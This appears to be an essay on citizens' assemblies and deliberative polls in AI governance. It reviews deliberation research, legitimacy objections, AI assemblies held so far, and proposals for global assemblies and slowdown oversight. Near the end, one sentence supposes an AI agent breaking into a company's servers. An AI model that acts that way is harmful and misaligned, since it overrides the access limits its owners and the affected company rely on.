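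In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly select every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best answer. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because it includes all six solvers and its rival includes only one. Real experts are not identical copies. Ten people painting a house would probably divide up the work instead of all painting the same wall, as ten copies of a program would.

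Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten search routines picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but doubts that diversity explains it. Groups she picked to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Several researchers have published replies to her criticism, mostly about the simulation.

Romaniega stresses that every solver in the model scores solutions in the same way. This is the most damaging point for assemblies, because citizens who disagree about privacy or fairness would score them differently. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity once the clones and some other assumptions are removed, though he still considers diversity valuable. Landemore herself describes her argument as a priori and leaves open how far its assumptions hold in real politics.

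The theorem therefore can't show that a random assembly would make better AI policy than a panel of experts. But people with different experience sometimes notice things the rest of a group has missed, and this weaker claim doesn't depend on the theorem. For example, the labeller points out that a rule on error checks means more work for the same pay, which she could also tell a panel of experts.

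### How deliberation changes opinions

The best-known test of deliberation in the United States is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe how more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. A control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after, which lets researchers separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news. According to Participedia, a research wiki, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by a statistically significant amount on 22 of 47 proposals. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that positive feelings towards the other party rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

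The control group stayed at home, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole weekend, including the briefing materials and the company of other participants, and can't isolate the effect of the discussion. The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, reports that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run and includes a question about why they later returned to their old views.

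The Stanford lab applied the same design to AI in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the country and 273 controls. Topics included AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. With groups of that size and opinion split almost evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 percentage points between their final answers. For the separate Colorado sample of 52 participants and 67 controls, the figure is about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after can detect smaller effects.

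A change of opinion doesn't show that a person has learned anything. Lindell, summarising earlier studies, notes that people who know less about a subject change their opinions more. Learning could explain this, but so could deferring to whoever sounds sure. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) gives some support to learning as the explanation, since it links opinion change to well-reasoned arguments, although participants took up those arguments selectively.

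Discussion can also make people more extreme. Members of a like-minded group tend to end up further in the direction they already favoured, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarisation. If most people in a room lean towards gun control, for example, they will usually support it more strongly after talking. Most of the arguments they hear favour it, and they also want the others' approval. Sunstein (2000) also describes how, once a consensus starts to form, people become reluctant to mention facts that contradict it.

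*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. It tested whether opinions became more alike, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the views of socially advantaged members, and found none of these effects to be strong or routine. Deliberative polls have moderators, balanced materials and mixed groups, which all work against polarisation. A citizens' assembly shares most of these safeguards, but its members also have to produce joint recommendations, which could add to the pressure to conform. If nine in ten members arrive wanting stricter rules on AI, even randomly mixed tables will be mostly like-minded.

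Luskin and colleagues measured where opinions moved, which doesn't reveal who spoke. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) reviews the wider research on small groups. In an experiment that Tali Mendelberg ran with Christopher Karpowitz and Lee Shaker, women spoke less and had less influence than men when they were few and the majority decided. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to reach a unanimous decision, or when women were numerous and the majority decided. The same gap could appear in a citizens' assembly that has few women and decides by majority vote.

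Moseley-Braun's success in the Senate shows that one person can sometimes prevail, but she had a vote and a public platform. Mansbridge also describes a 16-member Illinois commission, only one of whose members was a Black woman, that debated a law requiring alleged rapists to prove consent. Given the history of lynching and racist policing, Black women had particular reasons to be wary of such a law. Mansbridge could not tell whether the commission discussed those reasons, or how deeply.

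### Arguments read from cards

An assembly on AI at work could include data labellers, warehouse workers and employers as members who argue for their own views. A second assembly could instead have people who hold none of these views read the same words from cards. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who delivers it, so if everyone voted immediately after hearing the arguments, the second assembly might decide just as well as the first.

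The difference appears when a member asks, for example, whether labellers would accept the extra error checks if they earned an hourly wage. A labeller can answer and explain what happened the last time her contractor changed the pay. The reader can only repeat the card or guess. Organisers could write more cards, but they can't prepare for every question, especially on a subject where people are still working out what their interests are.

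The second assembly also has less evidence. When a labeller says that rechecking takes her two unpaid hours a day, the other members are hearing from somebody who has done the work, and they can ask her for details. When a reader says it, the other members know only that somebody wrote it down. Mansbridge writes of the "authority of experience", and thinks that secondhand portrayals often fall short where groups distrust each other or interests are unformed.

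The readers' agreement is also worth less, because it doesn't show whether any labeller would agree. If a labeller opposes a rule, hears the employers' case and then says she could work under a revised version, the members have learned that at least one labeller finds it acceptable.

People who are not labellers can still understand labelling. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that if an experience were closed to everyone who had not lived it, members of the group could not explain it to outsiders either. She also gives reasons for sometimes letting an outsider speak for a group, including the danger to members who would have to reveal that they belong to it. A labeller who could lose her contract might prefer to write the card herself and have someone else read it. If that person could take the assembly's questions back to her overnight, the assembly would recover much of what it had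 lost through her absence.

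## Whether randomly chosen citizens may speak for everyone else

An assembly's members may reason well together, but almost everyone who has to live with their recommendations took no part. Defenders of assemblies argue that these outsiders should accept the result because everyone had a fair chance of a seat, and the people chosen resemble the rest of us and studied the question for weeks. On this argument, the members' conclusion is roughly what we would think if we had done the same, so we can accept it almost as if it were our own.

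The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, discusses two central ideas about citizens' assemblies. The "mirror" is the idea that the group resembles the public, and the "filter" is the idea that deliberation removes opinions based on ignorance or manipulation. She argues that an assembly can't use both ideas to claim power over everyone else.

### A fair chance, a likeness and a considered view

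In a country the size of the UK, an assembly of 110 gives each person aged 16 or over about one chance in half a million of a seat. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati object in their book *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that an equal chance of power is different from equal power. They are quoted in Théophile Pénigaud de Mourgues's *The Oasis and the Mirage* as saying that the lottery equalises the probability of getting to "exercise unilateral power over others". A king chosen by a fair lottery would still have power that nobody else had. A single vote is also very unlikely to change an election, but voters all use theirs at once, and their choice between programmes limits what the winners can do. A fair lottery gives people no complaint about missing out on a seat, but they may still ask why they should obey those who got one.

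The claim that assembly members are like us can mean that they are ordinary people or that they share our interests and values. Ordinary people have no party career to protect, so they probably have no hidden agenda, which Lafont finds plausible. But the argument also needs members to share our interests and values, and they can't share everyone's, because an accurate sample of the public will disagree as the public does. Similarly, someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite.

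Suppose an assembly perfectly mirrors the public and votes 60 to 40 for a proposal. An outsider can infer at most that about 60% of the public would have agreed after studying it in the same way. If she has no idea how her values bear on the question, there is a 60% chance that she would have agreed too. If she knows that the proposal would take up two unpaid hours of her day, the chance may be far lower. A vote of 80 to 20 is much better evidence that she would have agreed, which is a good reason for the high thresholds that DemocracyNext recommends.

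Studying the question also makes the members less like the public. If 70% of them want longer prison sentences at the start and 40% do at the end, their final view is no longer the one most people hold. Lafont thinks that anyone who presents it as the voice of the people usurps that voice. Defenders can answer that they only claim to know what the public would think after studying the question. This answer is consistent, since a sample can match the public at the start and then show where study leads. Pénigaud de Mourgues adds that elected chambers also claim both to reflect the public's views and to refine them. But hypothetical agreement gives only weak authority. If a patient is awake, a surgeon still has to ask her before operating, even when sure that she would agree once informed.

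Defenders could stop claiming that assemblies mirror the population and argue instead that they make good decisions. Lafont then asks why the members should be citizens of the country at all. Organisers might get better decisions by adding foreigners, or by excluding people with a stake in the matter, as courts do with jurors. In an assembly on AI at work, this reasoning could give an overseas data labeller a better claim to a seat than many residents have, but it would not explain why residents should regard the result as their own.

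Pénigaud de Mourgues observed two French assemblies, one on climate change and one on the end of life. In a questionnaire, the great majority of the climate assembly's members said they represented themselves or people like them, not the wider public. He noticed that members at first based their legitimacy on being ordinary, but soon on what they had learned. By the end, the climate assembly's members distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. This is the change Lafont's argument predicts, though two assemblies in one country can't establish a general pattern.

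### Authorisation, accountability and the shortcut

People outside an assembly can neither choose its members nor dismiss them. Some theorists think the power to dismiss a representative matters less if voters have chosen someone who already shares their aims, but outsiders had no such choice. Lafont asks why people who disagree with an assembly's majority should trust it, when that majority is neither like them nor accountable to them.

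An elected government can give an assembly an indirect mandate from voters, as it does a court or a regulator, but a company that convenes one has no such mandate to give. How much accountability a government's mandate provides depends on who makes the final decision. Voters can blame ministers for a decision that ministers make, but if the assembly decides, ministers can say that the choice was not theirs, and the assembly will have disbanded by the next election.

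Ballangé (2024) suggests a different kind of accountability. Outsiders should trust an assembly's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can justify the results to people who were not there. Members may find it hard to give such justifications. The members Pénigaud de Mourgues met often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, and some forgot their reasons or may have made them up afterwards. Organisers could help by writing down reasons as members give them. Organisers should also be accountable for their own role, since he found that facilitators strongly shaped the discussions and that hardly anyone checked their work.

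Lafont's main complaint, developed in her 2019 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, is that a powerful assembly lets reformers avoid persuading the public. She discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a country has mild prison sentences that work well. An offender who received community service then commits a horrific crime, and opposition politicians win support by demanding harsher punishment, although it would do no good. Pettit would put a commission in charge of sentencing, whose members represent relevant expertise and the public as a whole.

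Lafont replies that voters would remain as easy to inflame as before. A European politician would find it very hard to bring back the death penalty, because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. Informing a few hundred people would only delay the public in settling the question, and it could cause resentment in the meantime.

This is a good reason to think that policies last longer when the public supports them, but some decisions can't wait for public support. A government may have to decide this year how often firms must recheck an AI system, and most people will never study the question. Legislators and regulators already settle such details without persuading everyone. Lafont's objection is much stronger on questions of principle, such as whether employers may use AI to monitor their staff at all.

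### Rule by lot

In 2014 the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing elections with random selection, a system he named "lottocracy" and describes in newDemocracy's *Politics Without Politicians* (2020) as "putting randomly selected citizens into political power". His plan has 20 legislative bodies whose members serve three-year terms. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore combines assemblies chosen by lot with crowdsourcing, in which anyone can contribute, and would have such assemblies take over at least part of the work of parliaments.

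Landemore and Guerrero both answer Lafont by pointing to the defects of elections. Landemore argues that a lottery gives people without money or connections a much more equal chance of governing. Guerrero blames parties for creating unnecessary disagreement. Advocates of rule by lot also tend to think that a small elite has captured electoral politics, so voters control much less than they appear to. If they are right, the public would lose less control by abolishing elections than Lafont fears, though it would still have no way to remove a bad assembly.

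Permanent bodies with real power would also attract people who want to buy influence. *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) predicts that members of Guerrero's legislatures would receive bribes, investment tips and offers of comfortable jobs after their terms. Secret ballots would make it harder for bribers to check how members voted. But if the debates were public, lobbyists could still reward members for what they said, so the openness that Ballangé asks for could weaken this protection. One-off advisory assemblies are at less risk because there is less to gain from bribing their members.

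Nobody knows how a legislature chosen by lot would behave. In the French assemblies, members formed close friendships and disliked any procedure that set them against each other, including majority votes. Pénigaud de Mourgues doesn't think anyone can predict whether either would last under the pressure of making binding decisions. He favors experiments to find out, and complains that Lafont and Urbinati hold sortition to a higher standard than anyone ever applied to elections.

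The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren propose a more modest role for assemblies, as trusted advisers. Nobody can study every public question, so people rely on newspapers, parties and unions. *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* calls assemblies "trusted information proxies" that can help people use their limited time and attention. Someone with an hour before a referendum could read what an assembly concluded and why.

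Lafont answers that a voter can't know whether the assembly's majority took the side she would have taken. If she reads the reasons and decides for herself, she is trusting her own judgement, not the assembly's. This seems too strict, because a voter who makes up her own mind still relies on the assembly to have found the main arguments and questioned the experts. A data labeller, for example, could believe the assembly's finding that a rule would mean more checking but reject its view that the extra checking was worth it.

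### Organised publics

Political scientists who study organising have a different objection, which is that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on deliberation and random selection and neglected the lasting groups through which people gain power, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements. People partly work out what they want by belonging to such groups. Groups that deal with each other for years also have a reason to compromise, because a group that loses one dispute may need allies in the next, whereas an assembly usually disbands after a few weekends.

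One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Muslim organisations, rural groups and child-care providers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The groups' leaders had spent years meeting and negotiating, and ISAIAH stayed together. The following year it helped win a large package of social legislation, although the package's supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

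Another example is the algorithm that decides which patients in the United States receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument over it at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Both cases turned out well, so we can't infer from them how often organised groups succeed.

The critics are right that unions offer authorisation and accountability that assemblies lack. A data labellers' union could choose its own spokesperson, replace her if she did badly and call a strike, none of which one labeller with a seat in an assembly can do. But labellers who work alone at home, for contractors in several countries, may have no union, while their employers can afford lobbyists. The critics also concede that organised groups can be dangerous (civic associations helped the Nazis rise in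 Weimar Germany) and that citizens' juries can play a supporting role. A union can also support an assembly's work by campaigning for a recommendation after the assembly has closed.

### What makes outsiders accept an assembly

There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether outsiders do in fact accept an assembly's conclusions.

In 2019 researchers surveyed 1,018 people in Northern Ireland about a one-day mini-public, in which 49 residents had discussed whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. Asked to rate from 0 to 10 how much the members were like them, respondents gave an average of 6.1, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Each extra point of likeness went with 0.65 points more support for advisory assemblies in general and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this one's outcome, both also out of 10. The members had favoured staying in the UK, but respondents who agreed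 with them were hardly more willing to accept the outcome than those who did not, once the researchers accounted for likeness and other factors.

But the researchers did not vary who the members were. People who already approve of assemblies may be quicker to see the members as similar to themselves. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow describes an experiment, also in Northern Ireland, that did vary the selection. It found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy, although individuals differed.

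Most other research has found that people judge a mini-public mainly by whether they like its recommendations. Those who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made, so the harder test is whether an assembly makes the losers more willing to accept it. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, asked 1,308 people in Ireland for their views on a universal basic income, then described an imaginary process in which parliament always decided against their wishes. Some read that parliament had acted alone. Others read that a mini-public had first recommended the same decision, and learned how closely its members matched the population. The table shows how much the mini-public changed their ratings, compared with parliament acting alone.

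| Make-up of the mini-public | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is substantial for people who had just lost. A five-point skew in membership cut the gain by about half or more, and even the best-run assembly of 100 could easily be skewed that much by chance. When the other side was overrepresented by 20 points, the gain disappeared.

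People may care less about this outside an experiment. During Luxembourg's climate assembly in 2022, researchers surveyed 2,250 people and gave some of them real figures about its members. Some learned that 43% of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population. On average, none of the figures clearly changed people's willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations. Acceptance did rise from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10 among respondents who had doubted the assembly and then read that it had the right share of Luxembourg nationals. But the researchers tested many subgroups, so this could be chance. The assembly had not yet recommended anything, which may explain the contrast with Ireland, where everyone had just lost and could blame the skew.

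Support also depends on what the government does with the recommendations. In an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, Van Dijk and Lefevere (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*) found that, compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and to lower it when the government adopted none. In a similar Irish experiment with 1,309 people, Germann, Marien and Muradova (*Scaling Up?*, 2022) found that the gain in legitimacy could vanish if politicians ignored the advice. A government that expects to ignore an assembly may therefore do better not to hold one.

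### To be heard, followed or obeyed

Most people seem to want assemblies to advise rather than decide. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between pairs of hypothetical mini-publics. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public that could make binding decisions than one that advised officials, and 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians and stakeholders alongside citizens. These effects are modest, and between 40% and 50% of respondents in each country had never heard of mini-publics. Respondents who had taken part in one were more open to binding powers, but there were only 264 of them.

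None of the objections shows that an assembly must speak for everyone to deserve a hearing, as long as it has something useful to say. Lafont herself suggests, in passages from her 2019 book reproduced in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), that a minority could use a mini-public's considered opinion to challenge what most people currently think. If an assembly opposed AI monitoring at work after hearing the evidence, opponents of monitoring could challenge the majority by asking what the assembly's members had learned that other people hadn't.

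An assembly can also reasonably claim that the government should follow its recommendations or explain why not. Its members have studied the question and have no political careers to protect, so their conclusions deserve serious attention even if the members don't perfectly represent the public. The government still decides, so voters can hold it to account, and its published reasons help them judge it. The claim is stronger for a finding of fact, or a proposal with 80% support, than for a 60 to 40 vote on a question of values. It also depends on people expecting the government to answer honestly. Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, argues that assemblies depend on people's confidence in the system that authorises and responds to them, so they may be least able to build trust where it is lowest.

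An assembly can claim to be obeyed only if some further act authorises it, even if the lottery was fair, the members resemble the public and they studied the issue carefully. In South Korea, the government promised to follow the reactor poll, and voters could punish it for doing so. In Ireland, voters decided on abortion themselves. Lafont and Urbinati would let citizens propose laws, have a mini-public select and amend the proposals, and then put them to a popular vote, so the mini-public would have a great deal of influence but not the final word.

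A legislature chosen by lot could also ask for citizens' consent in advance through a referendum, and later referendums could renew or withdraw it. Pénigaud de Mourgues argues that such a body has no right of its own to govern and could get its authority only from citizens' consent, so it would probably have to keep justifying itself to them.

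## Assemblies convened on AI and the powers proposed for them

The mini-publics held on AI so far have only given advice. The table lists six that met between 2024 and 2026. Four count as citizens' assemblies because their members agreed on a joint text, although the Belgian organisers called theirs a panel. The other two, which Stanford University ran, were deliberative polls.

| Mini-public | Convener | Format | People | Response |
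|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | Government | Assembly | 447 | Several parties backed its proposals in the legislature |
| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | Assembly | 60 | An official promised to pass on its messages |
| United States, October 2025 | Stanford | Deliberative poll | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | None reported |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | Two universities | Assembly | 40 | None reported |
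| United States and India, November 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | Deliberative poll | 503 | Companies welcomed the findings |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | County government | Assembly | 29 or 40 | The county council recognised its work |

### Switzerland and Snohomish County

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent each one a short survey and an invitation to attend for four days. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 volunteered, or about 2.5% of those invited. The organisers then picked 40 members by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political position. People with a university-level education made up 49% of the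 volunteers but only 37.5% of the final group. The survey also asked what people thought of AI, a kind of question that Climate Assembly UK had shown can make a large difference, but the organisers don't list this among the traits they balanced.

The members chose what to discuss. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They had only four days to cover all of AI, and some of the proposals are very general. In one, the members ask for legislation and an independent body to check that AI users behave ethically, but they don't say what would count as a breach.

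No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so nobody was obliged to reply to its members. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly, and the organisers said afterwards that they would look for ways to bring the results into later debates.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked its assembly a narrower question about how the county government should use AI, if at all. The idea came partly from local journalists, who had found that city officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The organisers posted thousands of letters, chose a demographically representative group from the replies, and offered members $500 and childcare for three weekends of work. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by one of the news organisations behind the investigation, gives the number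 of members as 29, as does Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. But New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 people starting work on the first weekend. One explanation is that 11 people dropped out. If so, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, and those who stayed may have been less representative of the county than the group originally selected.

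Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They passed 35, including recommendations that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that humans make all final decisions, and that a new oversight board classify each AI system by risk. KNKX reports that a proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 people, and one more vote would have passed it. The final report still lists the proposal because the organisers included every one that more than half the members supported. This was sensible, since a council that saw only the 35 would not know how close the members had come to agreeing about jobs.

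County councilmembers said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. One of them, Jared Mead, came to watch the vote and expected some ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others excellent. In July the council recognised the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, but this did not amount to adopting the recommendations. The county had agreed to listen but had not said it would explain any rejections. It had also already made many of its decisions. When assembly members saw the list of AI tools the county was using, which included licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to emergency operators, one member asked why the assembly was there at all.

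### Stanford's two polls

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a flat, but not programs that generate text or images. Participants also discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of firms that develop or use these algorithms. A deliberative poll suits this kind of subject because legislators who already have a text may want to know how informed people see each part of it, and a survey can show them. But the lab doesn't name any legislature or agency that had agreed to respond.

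The poll had control groups, which the Swiss assembly lacked. Members of the Swiss assembly reported at the end that they had come to see AI more favourably, but their reports do not show how much of this change came from the discussions rather than from the lectures or news stories that appeared between the two weekends.

The second poll, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names six companies as partners: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants came from national samples in the United States and India, and met on an AI-assisted online platform. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value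 in them.

Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising anything. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and for it to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing them from their location or language.

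The companies' replies were warm but vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta called public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, and hoped that others would copy the forum. Neither company named a product it would change. Meta had been interested in this format for some years. *Navigating the Future of AI*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an earlier forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States were asked how chatbots should interact with humans.

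### A claimed success in Taiwan

In Taiwan, criminals were using AI-generated likenesses of well-known people in fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, says that in 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do. It then chose 447 people to match the population and sat them at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussion, and a member had to persuade the other nine people at the table before an idea could advance.

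A language model then combined the proposals from the tables into a single package. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with it and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature later supported the package, and within a year impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94%.

These figures come from a convener, and the fall followed new political action as well as the assembly. Scammers may also have moved to other methods. Helping parties agree on what to do would still have been useful, even if the government could have written much the same policy alone. The conditions were also unusually good, since the problem was specific, the government wanted to act, hardly anyone would defend the scammers in public, and the assembly didn't have to restrain the government that had convened it.

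### Proposals for a global assembly

Local and national assemblies have little power over companies whose products reach most of the world. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly that would set the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries, and anyone else could contribute through online platforms. The United Nations would commission the process. Separate groups would design and run it, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, and former members of citizens' assemblies from both rich and poor countries.

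By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to start with assemblies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and language models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. The last and slowest stage would be assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

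The models in this plan interview people and summarise their answers rather than simulating them. A data labeller with a ChatGPT account could answer the questions herself and, in principle, check the summary against her answers. But no one at that stage would be chosen by lot. Although OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population.

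Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding the constitutions. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect text and improving it, but it doesn't give the text authority over the people it leaves out in the meantime. Women often had to fight for a long time to be included.

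Landemore also worries about the models that would do the summarising. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. If such a model condenses millions of answers, its leanings could end up in the draft. She suggests using several models, so that there is a record of where they disagree, and reporting results by region instead of as one global average. The human discussions that follow could catch other mistakes. But if time is short, the stages that would do most to correct the draft are the least likely to happen, and the world would be left with a document written by AI companies' models from answers the companies had collected.

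The constitution would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners cite against violators. Landemore adds that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. The governments and firms best placed to impose those penalties are among those the constitution is supposed to restrain.

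### A witness to a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI developers should slow down, and promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among chief executives isn't enough, because the United States and China each fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game-theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will go after the hare if he doubts that the others will stay.

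Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* gets 10*p* on average from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 0.6. Anything that makes each country more confident that the other will slow down can therefore change the outcome, even without a world government to enforce it.

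Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators could provide the verification, but a rival government has little reason to believe the result if the labs bring in the evaluators and define the danger levels themselves. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, representing humanity's diversity and independent of the labs and national governments.

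The members of an assembly could not inspect an AI system themselves, so they would have to rely on the evaluators. They could add a public judgement on whether the danger levels were acceptable and whether the evaluators had answered their questions. It is hard to say whether the Chinese or US government would trust that judgement. Members would still be citizens of particular countries, and their governments could put pressure on them.

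The argument also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If getting ahead while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 6, a country does better by racing whatever it expects the rival to do, and no witness can change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and some political leaders talk as if they were in one. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump's response to calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth less than it looks if it might ruin everyone. They may well be right about the danger, but a government will act as if it is in a stag hunt only if it believes that too.

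An assembly might help change that belief, or at least the politics around it. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and a poll can't show whether people would accept the drawbacks of a slowdown, but an assembly could ask its members to consider them.

### The Citizens' Track and a council of 100

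The United Nations already has a forum that an assembly could advise. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to assess the evidence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international decisions on AI. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it began designing a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America.

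This is a fairly modest claim to be heard, since the Dialogue can't bind AI companies. But communities could use a toolkit without waiting for a government or a company to convene them. Data labellers could hold an assembly in a city where many of them work and send its conclusions to the UN.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council with more power, drawn from a narrower public. A representative group of 100 people from across the United States would train for three months, then serve for two years and select three AI constitutions, which are documents that set out how AI models should behave. The labs would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. Because the council could choose only among other people's drafts, it would have much less control than its formal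 power suggests, particularly if the labs' drafts all left out the same thing.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

The proposals give assemblies different jobs, from writing a bill of rights to overseeing a slowdown. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group under "AI governance".

Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue those values. These decisions require judgement about common purposes, and they can usually wait for several weekends of discussion. The French climate convention did something similar when it turned an emissions target into policies while debating who should bear the burden.

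Citizens' assemblies are less suited to investigating technical incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, somebody has to find out how within hours or days, and few assembly members would have the skills. Telling a hundred people exactly how the agent did it could also help others repeat the attack.

Choosing an emergency response is also too urgent for an assembly, but officials shouldn't have unlimited discretion. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits in advance. For example, it might decide that a regulator may shut down a dangerous system for a week without asking anyone, but needs a court's approval to extend the shutdown. Officials could then act quickly within rules that the public had helped to write. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether they had kept to those rules, which is the fourth task Xiyue gives assemblies.

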